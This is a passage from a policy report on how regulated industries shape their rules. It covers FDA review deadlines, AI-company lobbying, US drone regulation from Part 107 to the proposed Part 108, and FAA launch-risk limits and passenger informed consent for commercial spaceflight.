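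FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the agency's own figures showed no statistically significant difference. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and three other colleagues, again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines might interfere with discussion late in a review. But the drugs approved just before deadlines were not a random sample, and a difficult application may both take longer to review and carry more risk.

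Other research found little harm from the user-fee system as a whole. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that the share of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons had risen only slightly, from 3.1 percent of those approved in the eight years before 1993 to 3.5 percent in the eight years after. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 had been lost to unsafe drugs.

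These results are compatible with Carpenter's. The extra reviewers may have sped up most decisions without making them worse, while the deadlines may have made a minority of decisions worse. If so, the remedy would be to keep the extra reviewers and make the deadlines more flexible.

### Early evidence on AI lobbying

Research on AI has so far covered how companies seek influence more than how much they have. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 mentioned advocacy and ten mentioned influence over academic research. These counts don't show which channel changed policy most. The interviews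 also took place before the US government began to restrict model releases, when a company had less reason to want a rule quickly.

Lobbying records show that OpenAI spent $1.76 million lobbying the US government in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, as *MIT Technology Review* reported in January 2025. The total doesn't show what the company asked for on any given bill, or whether it succeeded.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that more than half of the 143 members of the European committee drafting technical standards for the EU AI Act came from companies or consultancies. Membership is evidence of access, like the count of contacts in the EPA's files. To measure influence, a researcher would need successive drafts of the standards and a record of who proposed each change.

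### Firms that are still seeking entry

Apart from the drug research, these studies mostly concern businesses that could already operate and so often benefit from delay. Large plants' toxic emissions were almost unregulated before 1990, and a factory could generally keep operating while the EPA wrote its rule. Courts set deadlines for 66 of the 90 air-pollution rules, probably because environmental groups had sued. Under a default prohibition, the developer needs the agency to act quickly. Withdrawal of a proposed rule might count as a success for a carmaker, but it would leave such a developer unable to sell its product.

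The usual way of scoring influence, which records only whether the government's role grew or shrank, is also unreliable here. Suppose a government legalised the pavement robots in the earlier example, but set an injury limit twice as strict as the manufacturers had proposed. A researcher using this method would count the end of the ban as a win for industry. To learn anything about safety, the researcher would have to compare the limit with the one the manufacturers requested and with the injury rate they already achieved.

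The findings about early access probably carry over better. The EPA could inspect working factories and read state permits, but a regulator facing a new technology may have no operating data except what applicants supply. It therefore has even more reason to consult them before it starts drafting. It is less clear that the regulator will yield to them, because it can leave the prohibition in place until it is satisfied.

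Drug companies are the closest comparison to AI developers, although many of them already sell other products and expect to deal with the FDA for decades. They accepted a demanding test and bargained over how long the FDA could take to apply it. If Carpenter and colleagues are right, a review deadline can weaken protection even when the safety standard stays the same.

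## Drones in the United States: from case-by-case exemptions to general rules

The United States at first prohibited commercial drone flights by default, and the record of how operators gained permission to fly is unusually full. It includes film companies' manuals, committee reports with draft regulations attached, and letters of dissent. Drones also had to enter airspace that small aeroplanes, helicopters and crop dusters already used, and associations represented the pilots of those aircraft.

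### The ban and the first exemptions

In February 2007 the FAA announced that nobody could fly an unmanned aircraft in US airspace without specific authority. Hobbyists could still fly under a voluntary guideline for model aircraft, but businesses could not, even with the same aircraft. A company could apply for an experimental certificate, which covered research, training and demonstrations but not paid work.

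The ban rested on a policy notice. Raphael Pirker, a drone pilot, challenged it after the FAA tried to fine him $10,000 over a promotional flight at the University of Virginia. A judge threw out the fine in March 2014, ruling that the FAA had no binding rule on such aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board reversed that decision in November, so the ban survived.

The FAA had been working towards a general rule since 2008, when it chartered a committee on small drones that included manufacturers, pilots' groups and model-aircraft enthusiasts. The committee made its recommendations in 2009, and the FAA first tried to turn them into one broad rule with stricter requirements for riskier flights, much as it regulates crewed aircraft. It later concluded that this would take too long and decided to legalise the least risky flights first.

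Congress was impatient too, and in the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 it ordered a rule on small drones. Section 333 of the Act also allowed the government to clear some drones for flight before the rule was ready. Officials had to consider a drone's size, weight and speed, and whether it would stay within the operator's sight.

Film companies were the first to use Section 333 successfully. With help from the Motion Picture Association of America, seven aerial filming firms petitioned the FAA in mid-2014, and six of them received exemptions that September. The firms had submitted their own operating manuals and offered to use licensed private pilots, keep the drone in sight and fly only over closed sets. The FAA accepted these terms and added others, including an inspection before every flight and a ban on flying at night. Each firm had to follow its own manual, except where the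 FAA's conditions differed. The drones had to weigh less than 55 pounds and fly below 400 feet.

The FAA reused many of these conditions for later applicants. The agency had granted more than 5,000 exemptions by the time a general rule took effect in August 2016.

### Part 107: the limits that industry accepted and the one it fought

That general rule was Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, which the FAA had proposed in February 2015. Several of its limits match the film companies' exemptions, but they have different origins.

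Congress set the weight limit in the 2012 Act, which defined a small drone as one weighing less than 55 pounds. The FAA chose the height limit. It first proposed 500 feet, the minimum height for most crewed aircraft over open country except during takeoff and landing. It then lowered the limit to 400 feet to leave a gap between drones and other traffic. Large operators could accept the lower limit. In July 2015 Amazon, which wanted to deliver parcels by drone, had suggested keeping the band from 400 to 500 feet empty.

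Amazon fought the requirement that operators keep their drones in sight, because it made long delivery routes impossible. Its vice-president Paul Misener complained to a Senate subcommittee in March 2015 that the FAA was giving too little attention to automated flight beyond visual line of sight. The FAA kept the requirement but allowed waivers from it. A waiver did not, however, let a firm carry other people's goods for pay beyond the operator's sight. To do that, delivery companies had to qualify as air carriers and obtain further exemptions.

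The industry's clearest gain was easier requirements for pilots. Section 333 had let the FAA exempt a drone from certification but not its pilot, so a photographer had to learn to fly an aeroplane to operate a quadcopter. Part 107 requires new operators to pass a written test of aeronautical knowledge and a security check, but not a flying test or a medical examination.

The FAA does not examine the aircraft either. Part 107 requires no airworthiness certificate, and the operator inspects the drone before each flight instead. To compensate, the rule keeps drones away from other people and property. It requires drones to give way to all other aircraft, and it originally banned flights over anyone not involved in the operation.

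The FAA relaxed that ban in 2021, after another committee studied the subject, and introduced a pass-fail test for drones. In one category, a drone that hits someone must do no more harm than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds of energy, roughly the energy of an 11-pound weight falling one foot. Another category has a limit of 25 foot-pounds and tighter restrictions on where the drone may fly. The manufacturer tests its own design and declares that it complies.

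How lenient Part 107 was depended on the firm. A film company already flew a light drone at low altitude and within sight, so the rule barely restricted it and removed the need for a pilot's licence. Amazon would have chosen riskier flights than the rule allowed.

### The 2021 committee on flight beyond sight

In June 2021 the FAA chartered a new committee to recommend rules for flight beyond visual line of sight, with Amazon's drone business as an industry co-chair. In the charter, the FAA asked for rules to make such flights "safe, scalable, economically viable, and environmentally advantageous", which made commercial viability one of the committee's goals alongside safety.

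The committee's final report, the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Aviation Rulemaking Committee* (2022), contains some 70 recommendations and a draft regulation headed "Part 108". The FAA's later proposal is also numbered Part 108. According to Commercial UAV News' *General Aviation's Position on the Release of the FAA BVLOS Report*, 44 of the committee's 86 members approved the report as written, 20 approved it with comments, ten rejected it, four abstained and eight returned no ballot.

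Much of the opposition came from crewed aviation. The president of Helicopter Association International said the recommendations would "greatly increase risk to current airspace operators", according to AIN's *HAI Pans FAA Report on BVLOS Uncrewed Aircraft Ops* (2022). The 300,000-member Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) also refused its support. In later comments to the FAA, AOPA (2025) complained that all the committee's industry leaders came from the drone side and routinely minimised or dismissed other views, and it described crewed aviation's rejection as universal. However, the business-aviation association, NBAA (2022), responded more mildly in public.

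The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a different complaint in its ballot in the FAA's *Statement of Concurrence / Non-Concurrence* (2022). It wrote that industry representatives had led the committee, set its agenda and "dominated in numbers". The foundation wanted compulsory privacy rules for drones but got voluntary ones. It praised the FAA's staff for their openness, but said jargon had kept people from outside aviation out of important discussions.

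### Who gives way to whom

The fiercest argument was over the committee's proposal to end drones' duty to give way to all other aircraft below 500 feet. A crewed aircraft would keep its priority if it broadcast its position with ADS-B Out, which transmits its GPS location about once a second, or with a simpler beacon. Otherwise it would have to give way to the drone. Within 100 feet of a structure such as a power line, drones would have priority over all other aircraft. A drone would still have to avoid colliding with any aircraft it had detected.

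The FAA committee justified the change partly by pilots' limited ability to see other aircraft. It estimated from earlier research that a pilot has about a 70 percent chance of spotting an aircraft in view. Because a typical cockpit gives a view of about a quarter of the surrounding airspace, the committee calculated that pilots detect and avoid only 17.5 percent of intruding aircraft. It also noted that few crewed aircraft fly below 500 feet, and that 107,000 of the 220,000 active light and private aircraft already had ADS-B, which broadcasts an aircraft's position. Drones could also take over dangerous work such as crop spraying and power-line patrols, and the FAA could approve them sooner if they didn't need sensors to find aircraft that were not broadcasting.

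The numbers behind this case were weak. The committee cited four collisions in 988 million flight hours, but those were between aircraft flying on instruments and aircraft flying by eye. Nearly all pilots at very low altitude fly by eye, and the committee knew of no study of encounters between two aircraft flown that way. In a footnote, it estimated one collision per 1.08 million hours for visual flight, a rate well over 100 times higher. Many of those collisions happen near airports, so neither rate applies to a crop duster over an empty field.

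For flights close to structures, the committee relied on a study of a single length of transmission line. The study had been prepared for a drone project at Xcel Energy, a utility that has to inspect its power lines.

AOPA drew the opposite conclusion from similar research on eyesight. It cited an Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study in which the modelled chance of a pilot seeing a small drone was always far below 50 percent, and often below 10 percent. Pilots can't give way to drones they don't see. AOPA added that drones can stop and hover, that hills and buildings can block ADS-B signals, and that helicopters, seaplanes and crop dusters often fly below 500 feet. It wanted drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it was broadcasting, and wanted drone operators, as the newcomers, to pay for the equipment.

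Both sides had a point. Low rates of detection by eye are a good reason to use electronics, but they do not show that aircraft without electronics should have to give way.

### The committee's draft and the FAA's proposal

Congress took up some of the committee's ideas before the FAA did. Section 930 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 ordered a rule on drone flights beyond the operator's sight. It allowed the FAA to accept a manufacturer's declaration of compliance and barred the agency from requiring the type certificate that an ordinary aircraft design needs. The FAA published its Part 108 proposal in August 2025.

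| Subject | Committee's draft, 2022 | FAA's proposal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft not broadcasting its position | Gives way to the drone below 500 feet | Gives way to the drone, except in airspace around busy airports, during take-off or landing, or over the most densely populated areas |
| What the drone must detect | Aircraft that broadcast | Aircraft that broadcast; all aircraft around busy airports and over the most densely populated areas |
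| Individual pilot | New licence rating with a knowledge test | No pilot certificate; the company trains its staff |
| Company | Operating certificate for most flights with one pilot and many drones | Permit for lower-risk work, certificate for other work |
| Approval of the aircraft | From the operator's own judgement up to a maker's declaration plus inspection, depending on risk | Acceptance based on industry consensus standards |
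| Largest aircraft | 800,000 foot-pounds of kinetic energy | 1,320 pounds |

The FAA kept the committee's principle on right of way and added exceptions. AOPA welcomed the requirement to detect all aircraft around busy airports, and asked why it applied only there. The FAA chose that airspace because low-flying traffic is heaviest there. But the committee had written its right-of-way scheme mainly for uncontrolled airspace, so some of the FAA's additions cover places the committee had largely left to air traffic control.

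The FAA was less demanding than the committee about pilots. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the proposal moves responsibility from the individual to the company. The company would have to appoint an operations supervisor to oversee safety and flight coordinators to monitor flights. This suits a firm with hundreds of automated drones better than a self-employed pilot. The proposal would also end the waivers many small operators depend on, according to DroneXL, a trade site. It reports a warning from Pilot Institute, a training company, that smaller businesses can't afford the level of automation they would need instead.

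The two texts are most similar on aircraft approval. The committee wanted makers of smaller drones to declare that their products met an FAA-accepted method, based on industry standards. The FAA could audit them later but would not have to check anything first. Larger drones would also need a final inspection by the FAA or someone it designated. According to an FAA fact sheet, no drone would need a traditional airworthiness certificate under the proposal, and manufacturers would develop and test their aircraft to meet consensus standards.

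The size limits are also close. The committee based its limit on a light sport aircraft, a small aeroplane with one or two seats. The traditional US weight limit for that class is 1,320 pounds, and a drone of that weight would reach 800,000 foot-pounds of kinetic energy at about 135 miles per hour.

The FAA was clearly stricter than the committee on one point, though. For flights that would pass only briefly over people, the committee would have let the operator decide whether a drone of any size up to the limit met a short list of minimum capabilities. The FAA proposed an acceptance process instead.

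The proposal also limits acceptance to drones made in the United States or in countries with a suitable airworthiness agreement, and no such agreements yet exist for drones. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), manufacturers and public safety agencies warned that this would exclude the vast majority of drones now in use. American manufacturers would gain in the way Salop and Scheffman describe, since the rule would hurt their foreign competitors far more than them. Supporters justify the restriction on national security grounds.

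### Comments, delay and White House review

The public had 60 days to comment, and the Department of Transportation refused requests for more time. About 3,100 comments arrived, and more than half of them discussed right of way. The National Agricultural Aviation Association, the crop-dusting trade body, claimed in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". Other groups objected to the restriction on drones broadcasting ADS-B, which the FAA imposes because so many drones could overload the frequencies.

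In January 2026 the FAA held two listening sessions with drone manufacturers and industry associations. Most speakers favoured electronic transmitters, but some supported a requirement for drones to detect other aircraft. A manufacturer that has already paid for cameras or radar could profit from such a requirement if its competitors have not.

The FAA then reopened the comment period for 14 days, until 11 February. Its notice, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), acknowledges "significant practical concerns" about making crewed aircraft give way. Yet all seven questions in the notice concern equipment that crewed aircraft might carry, such as cheaper alternatives to ADS-B, and none concerns the cost of giving drones better sensors. The FAA also remarked that commenters who wanted drones to do the detecting had offered no solutions to the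 practical problems. This suggests that the agency was looking for a way to make small aircraft easier to detect.

The FAA sent a final rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) announced that the helicopter association, now called Vertical Aviation International, would take part in meetings with the reviewers. The 2024 Act required the FAA to issue the rule by 7 December, 16 months after the proposal. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the rule was still under review the morning after the deadline. The final text is not public, so nobody outside the government can yet say what the comments changed.

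The delay hurts the drone industry. Its trade association, AUVSI, called for immediate publication of the new rule and said operators had built their plans around the timetable. Pilots' groups lose little by waiting, because most drones must still give way to crewed aircraft until the rule takes effect.

### What the safety data can and can't show

The committee's chairs called the industry's safety record "stellar". They counted no deaths and one serious injury in all drone flights under the FAA's main sets of operating rules up to early 2022. They wrote of "many flights" but gave no total for flight hours, so readers can't calculate a rate of deaths or injuries. To show with 95 percent confidence that drones collide with other aircraft no more often than the committee's figure for visual flight, operators would need about 3.2 million hours without a collision. Flights within the operator's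 sight would also be poor evidence about flights out of sight.

Data on near misses are no better. Pilots and others had reported more than 6,000 drone sightings since 2014, according to an older government report summarised in AVweb's *FAA Needs Better Drone-Safety Plans*. FAA officials said that for most of these sightings, they could not verify that a small drone was involved. Radar often misses small drones, and pilots struggle to identify them. In 2017 a hobbyist's drone hit an Army helicopter near New York, and in January 2025 another drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. Both operators had lost sight of their drones and were breaking the rules, so their accidents are little help in estimating how often an approved company would cause a collision.

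Approved companies have accidents too. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit a crane in Arizona. AOPA reported that the next day Amazon ruled out a fault in the drones or their supporting technology, and that it resumed deliveries on 3 October with extra inspections of the landscape.

The best figures are for permissions. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, counted more than 1,000 waivers for flight beyond the operator's sight by December 2025. Most of them relied on receiving ADS-B signals to detect other aircraft. That method can't detect a glider, balloon or crop duster without a transmitter, and many of these are legally exempt from carrying one. Several people in general aviation told GAO that drones would be safest with ADS-B plus a camera, microphone or radar, but others in the industry pointed out that the extra weight brings its own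 risks. The waiver count doesn't show how many flights each holder made or how many of them went wrong.

### Lenient, rigorous or procedural?

Part 107 mostly limits where and how people fly, which reduces harm by keeping drones away from the situations in which they could do the most damage. Apart from the injury limits of 2021, it does not regulate the aircraft itself or set outcomes that a drone must meet, and nobody measures collision risk. The FAA can refuse a pilot's certificate or a waiver, and the operator has to keep the drone in sight until a waiver is granted, however long the decision takes. An operator who breaks the rules can be fined or lose the certificate. These limits are not lenient for a delivery company, but they are not rigorous in this report's sense either.

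For flights beyond the operator's sight, the FAA committee's report recommends measurable limits on the risk to people in other aircraft and to people on the ground, both based on the fatality rates of light aircraft. These limits would have come close to a rigorous rule, but the committee also wanted to let operators prove compliance by qualitative methods. The benchmark is also generous to drones. People on the ground may tolerate the risk from a few private aeroplanes, but more people will die if drones fly many more hours at the same rate of fatal accidents.

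Published accounts of the proposal describe consensus standards and categories of population density instead of a maximum fatality rate. If those accounts are right, whether a drone can fail its tests would depend largely on standards that industry bodies write and the FAA accepts, and manufacturers would run the tests. The FAA could still refuse a permit, a certificate or a standard, which would give it much more control over companies than it has under Part 107.

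The proposal looks lenient on collisions in open country. A drone would only have to detect aircraft that broadcast their position, as most waiver holders' drones already do, and it would gain a priority that drones do not have under Part 107. The proposal is much stricter around busy airports, where a drone would have to detect every aircraft. CSIS criticises applying the same requirement over crowded areas, because the number of people below affects the damage from a falling drone but not the chance of meeting an aeroplane. A sparsely populated farming district may have far more low-flying aircraft than a suburb.

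### How far other airspace users limited leniency

Crewed-aviation groups have so far slowed Part 108 more visibly than they have changed it. In 2022 the pilots' groups failed to stop the committee's report, and in 2025 the FAA adopted the report's central idea on right of way over their objections. Their comments probably helped to get the proposal reopened, since the FAA did so on the subject that more than half of all commenters had raised. But the FAA had its own reasons for caution. It had made drones give way under Part 107 because small drones are hard to see, and it limited operators' freedom to judge their own aircraft even though pilots complained mainly about something else.

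Some of the pilots' groups that warned of collisions were also defending their members' jobs, since the committee expected drones to take over work from crop dusters and inspection helicopters. AOPA also argued that the FAA should give priority to the parts of the industry that pay into the federal aviation trust fund, which is unrelated to safety. This resembles Yandle's account of bootleggers and Baptists, except that the same groups have both the economic and the public-interest motive. Their safety argument may still be correct. They know where low-flying aircraft go, and they exposed the committee's assumption that the sky was nearly empty.

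Existing pilots may also win the argument over the drones' priority but still have to pay for transmitters on their small aircraft. Such a final rule could reduce collisions while leaving those pilots with much of the cost. That outcome would not fit a simple story of capture, or one in which rival users kept the rule strict for drone companies.

People on the ground were more weakly represented than pilots. Privacy groups and local governments had seats on the committee, but the pilots' associations had technical staff, a long relationship with the FAA and members who could describe close encounters in the air. The committee's report did not include the privacy groups' demand for compulsory rules. A rival industry is a useful check on developers where its own members are at risk, but it has much less reason to defend people who live under a delivery route.

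## Commercial space launch: risk limits for bystanders, informed consent for passengers

People who live beneath a rocket's path are protected by a numerical limit on the danger they face, unlike people beneath a drone delivery route. Paying passengers on the same rocket have no such limit and instead sign a form acknowledging that the flight could kill them. The FAA oversees the same companies for both bystanders and passengers, so commercial space launch comes close to a controlled comparison.

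### The launch licence

Under the Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984, a private company needs a federal licence to launch a rocket from the United States, and an American company needs one to launch from anywhere else. The Act therefore prohibits private launches by default, but the industry had reason to welcome the licence because previously no single agency could give permission. Space Services Inc., which in 1982 launched the first privately funded rocket to reach space, had to collect approvals from several agencies, including an arms-export licence from the State Department.

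The FAA now issues launch licences on behalf of the Department of Transportation. It reviews the danger to the public, the environmental effects, the payload, the company's insurance and any conflict with national security or foreign policy. Once it accepts an application as complete enough, it has 180 days to decide, but the company cannot launch without a licence even if the FAA misses that deadline.

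The law also directs the FAA to promote the industry it licenses. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026) explains that the FAA has to regulate safety while carefully considering how any regulation would affect the industry. The Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) reports that some members of Congress have asked whether one agency can do both jobs. In 1996, after an airliner crash in Florida, Congress removed a similar duty to promote aviation from the FAA's mandate, but it left the duty to promote space launch in place.

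### One casualty in 10,000 launches

The main limit on public risk concerns expected casualties. This is the average number of people outside the operation whom a launch would kill or seriously injure if the company could repeat it a great many times. The average may not exceed 0.0001 per launch, or one casualty in 10,000 launches. In its simplest form, the calculation multiplies three numbers:

expected casualties = chance of failure × area of dangerous debris × people per unit of area

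Suppose a rocket has a 5 percent chance of failing over a district, and its debris would endanger anyone within a total of 100 square metres, or 0.0001 square kilometres. If 10 people live on each square kilometre, a failure would hit 0.001 people on average. Expected casualties are then 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005, which is half the limit of 0.0001. If 50 people live on each square kilometre, the figure is 0.00025, which exceeds the limit. The company could then choose an emptier route, cut the chance of failure to 2 percent, or design the rocket to leave less dangerous debris. Real analyses repeat this calculation for each stage of the flight and each way the rocket might fail, and they allow for wind, buildings, blast and toxic gas.

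A second limit protects the people most at risk. No member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty. If the debris in the example is equally likely to land anywhere within 50 square kilometres, each resident's chance of being hit is 0.1 in a million. If it would all land within 2 square kilometres, the chance is 2.5 in a million, and the company would have to clear the area or change the flight, even though expected casualties are the same.

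Until 2016, the FAA allowed 0.00003 expected casualties for each of three dangers: debris, blast and toxic gas. That year it set the present collective limit of 0.0001 for all three together, as the launch ranges run by the military and NASA had done. The total barely changed, but a rocket whose only real danger was debris was now allowed more than three times as many expected casualties as before.

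These limits are rigorous on paper, because the FAA can refuse a licence for a launch that fails them. How rigorous they are in practice depends largely on who supplies the inputs. An applicant can do the analysis itself, hire a consultancy or pay a government range to do it, and the FAA reviews the method.

Flight records can't yet confirm the answers. By March 2026 the FAA had licensed more than 900 launches and 54 reentries. If each had carried the maximum permitted risk, the expected total would be about 0.1 casualties. Even if the true risk were ten times the limit, there would be a roughly 40 percent chance of no casualties, assuming that casualties occur one at a time.

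### What launch companies asked for in 2018

In 2018 the president directed the department to simplify its launch rules, and the FAA asked an Aviation Rulemaking Committee of space companies for advice. The committee's *ARC Recommendations Final Report* (2018) appeared less than seven weeks after its first meeting.

The companies called the existing expected-casualty limit an appropriate standard and did not ask for a higher one. For individuals, they proposed a limit of one in a million. They wanted to choose how to meet these limits, arguing that "means of compliance may vary and should be left to the operator". They also complained, fairly, about duplication. One company estimated that its licensing team spent more than a quarter of its effort on differences between the FAA's requirements and those of the government ranges.

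The hardest argument was over flight safety systems, which destroy or shut down a rocket that strays off course. The old rules required most conventional rockets to have one that was 99.9 percent reliable. The committee wanted to make the system optional for any company that could meet the casualty limit without it. The FAA asked how such a company would guard against an unlikely disaster, given how uncertain estimates of failure are. The committee suggested choosing safer flight paths, shutting down engines and dumping propellant. One unnamed member disagreed, arguing that a safety system should be compulsory wherever a disaster was physically possible and other controls were not good enough.

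Lockheed Martin refused to endorse the responses. It was uneasy about removing safety requirements, or turning them into guidance, before anyone had specified what would replace them. For example, it wanted to keep the rules on rest for launch crews.

Some requests would have weakened protection without changing the risk limit. The 2018 committee wanted the FAA to stop counting permanent staff of neighbouring launch companies as members of the public, arguing that they knowingly work in a hazardous place. The calculated public risk of a launch near busy neighbours would then have fallen, though the actual danger would have stayed the same. The committee also wanted less demanding checks for experienced operators, and suggested that three successful flights should count as experience. Even a rocket that fails half the time has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding three times in a row.

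### Part 450: the same limit with new tests

A year later, the FAA published its proposal, *Streamlined Launch and Reentry Licensing Requirements* (2019), which it said advanced the committee's ideas. The final rule, Part 450 of the federal space regulations, took effect in March 2021 and replaced four older sets of rules with one performance-based set. Companies with older licences had until March 2026 to switch.

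The industry got the freedom to choose its methods, though the FAA must approve each one. It got part of what it wanted on neighbouring staff, who are still protected but under looser limits of 0.0002 expected casualties for the group and a one in 100,000 chance of becoming a casualty for each person. The limits for everyone else on the ground stayed the same.

The FAA was stricter than the committee had wanted in two respects. It required companies to count the risk to ships far from the launch site, without raising the limit to compensate. It also refused to let companies justify flying without an abort system by expected casualties alone. A company that wants to fly without one must normally also calculate conditional expected casualties, which assumes that a failure has already happened, and the result may not exceed 0.001 for any reasonably foreseeable type of failure.

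In the earlier example, with 10 people per square kilometre, a failure would hit 0.001 people on average, which just passes the conditional test. With 50, it would hit 0.005. Cutting the chance of failure from 5 percent to 2 percent would bring the launch over the denser area within the main limit, but it would still fail the conditional test, which ignores how likely a failure is. The FAA adopted this test to prevent rare events that could kill many people at once.

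### Slow licensing and the pressure to loosen the rule

Companies soon complained that the new system was slow. They described months or years of preliminary discussions before the 180-day clock started, and reviewers who saved up comments and sent them in large batches. The *Launch and Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee Recommendation Report* (2026) attributes many of the delays to how the FAA applies the rule, not to the rule's text. FAA leaders have acknowledged that the agency's workload has outgrown its staff.

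Part of the delay probably comes from the freedom the industry had requested. The FAA has to decide whether each company's proposed method works, whereas under a rule that prescribes a method, an inspector only has to check that the company used it. The companies now want the agency to publish more examples of methods it will accept, which would reduce the kind of uncertainty that Stern measured for medical devices.

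In August 2025 an executive order told the Transportation Secretary to reconsider Part 450 and to change or repeal it where appropriate and lawful. The FAA's new review committee reported in March 2026. Of the 22 members who returned ballots, nearly all came from launch companies or other space businesses. The ballots listed no airline, pilots' union or local government, so launch companies met none of the organised opposition that drone companies faced from pilots. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, did object to one recommendation that seemed to exempt existing licence holders from future changes indefinitely, and suggested giving them about five years to comply.

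This time the industry questioned the limit itself. The 2026 committee asked the FAA to consider raising it, and pointed out that government ranges had adopted the figures more than 15 years earlier. It argued that strict limits push nearly all launches over the same stretches of ocean, which increases the danger to ships, and that they may rule out new inland launch sites. The complaint about ships is somewhat persuasive, because the FAA had added a source of risk without explaining why the old limit on total risk was still right. Better knowledge of rockets is a weaker argument for raising the limit, because it makes the estimates more accurate but does not show that the public should accept more casualties.

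The growing number of launches is arguably a reason for a stricter limit. The rule caps the risk from each launch but not the total for a year, so total risk can rise as launches become more frequent. The FAA put forward an alternative in which the whole industry would share an annual risk budget, and each mission's allowance would depend on how much the rocket can carry. Some committee members were intrigued, but the committee could not agree on any approach.

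The committee also wanted to replace the conditional test with a requirement that disasters be "extremely remote". It argued, with good reason, that the test suits some vehicles badly. A capsule returning from orbit often has to cross populated land, and blowing it up would only scatter the debris. The remaining way to comply is to demonstrate reliability, which FAA guidance equates with 87,000 flights without a failure. But whether a disaster is "extremely remote" is a matter of judgement, so a company could more easily argue that it meets that requirement than that it meets a numerical limit.

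So far, the FAA has proposed narrower changes to its safety rules than the committee requested. According to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026), the agency published three proposals on 9 November and gave the public until 9 December to comment. One would let a company skip the conditional test for a spacecraft that falls out of orbit uncontrolled, if the company showed that the craft would break into pieces too scattered to injure several people at once. The limit on expected casualties would still apply. The FAA estimates that the change would save each applicant about 60 hours of engineering work, worth $5,777.

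Another proposal would let a company switch its abort system off for one phase of flight and on again for a later one. The third concerns a separate conditional limit of 0.01 for rockets that have an abort system. Some applicants had calculated one figure for flights they aborted and another for flights that strayed, and the FAA would require a single average. If nine in ten off-course flights ended in an abort with a figure of 0.002, and the tenth had a figure of 0.05, the weighted average would be 0.0068, and the flight would pass even though one outcome was five times the limit.

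| Source of the change | Limit on public risk | How a company shows compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Industry committee's requests, 2018 | Same numbers, but neighbouring launch staff no longer count as public | Company chooses the method; abort system optional |
| Part 450, in force since 2021 | Same numbers for most people, looser for neighbouring staff; distant ships now count | FAA approves each company's method; conditional test for most flights without an abort system |
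| Industry committee's requests, 2026 | FAA should consider raising it | "Extremely remote" replaces the conditional number |
| FAA proposals, November 2026 | No change | Evidence of break-up can replace the conditional test for uncontrolled reentries; abort by phase; one averaged figure |

Other proposals from 2026 concern the environment and paperwork. In July the FAA proposed to waive requirements under 13 other laws where it considers them unnecessary for safety, national security or foreign policy. The FAA's *LIFTOFF* (2026) presents the waivers as a way to make approvals faster and easier. The committee had asked only for narrower environmental reviews and more use of other agencies' findings. Environmental groups oppose the waivers, as do aviation-safety advocates worried about debris, according to the magazine Flying. In October the U.S. Department of Transportation announced five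 changes, including electronic applications and a single submission for three safety analyses, and said they would maintain safety standards. The limit on expected casualties remains in place, but Ryan (2026), in *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*, reports that a broader overhaul of licensing will follow in 2027.

### The bar on passenger-safety rules

In 2004 SpaceShipOne became the first privately built craft to carry a person to space. Congress responded that year by giving the Department of Transportation authority over the safety of people on board, but barred it from using most of that authority for eight years. Supporters call this the "learning period", because it gives companies time to develop their vehicles before the government regulates them. Congress later extended it to 2015, to 2023 and, after several shorter extensions, to 1 January 2028.

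The FAA can still make a rule about a design or practice that has killed or seriously injured someone on board, or has come close to doing so. It can also protect the crew where public safety depends on them. A disabled crew could lose control and crash into people below, so the FAA requires trained pilots, life support, smoke detection and fire suppression. Passengers benefit from these requirements only because they share a cabin with the crew.

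Informed consent is the main safeguard for passengers. The company must tell them in writing that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying people. It must also describe the known hazards, warn that there may be unknown ones, and disclose the safety record of its own vehicle and of others that have carried people. Passengers can ask questions before they sign. The FAA's *Human Space Flight* says that the agency verifies this process before launch, and that nobody may fly as a passenger until the vehicle has performed as intended on a test flight. Passengers must also waive claims against the company and the government.

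Apart from the test flight, this is a procedural rule. A company that disclosed a one-in-ten chance of death could comply with it.

The exceptions had their main test on 31 October 2014, when Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up over California on a test flight, killing the co-pilot and seriously injuring the pilot. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the co-pilot had unlocked the craft's movable tail too early. It faulted the builder, Scaled Composites, for not guarding against a single human error that could destroy the vehicle. It also criticised the FAA's review of the company's hazard analysis, and some of the agency's technical staff told investigators that managers had filtered out questions not directly related to public safety. The accident gave the FAA legal grounds for a rule, but the agency did not issue one. The Congressional Research Service notes that the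 Safety Board had not recommended new regulations.

That was the only catastrophic failure in 36 licensed or permitted suborbital flights with people on board up to May 2025, a rate of 2.8 percent. The 15 orbital flights had none, but so few flights without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 18 percent.

### The dispute over ending the learning period

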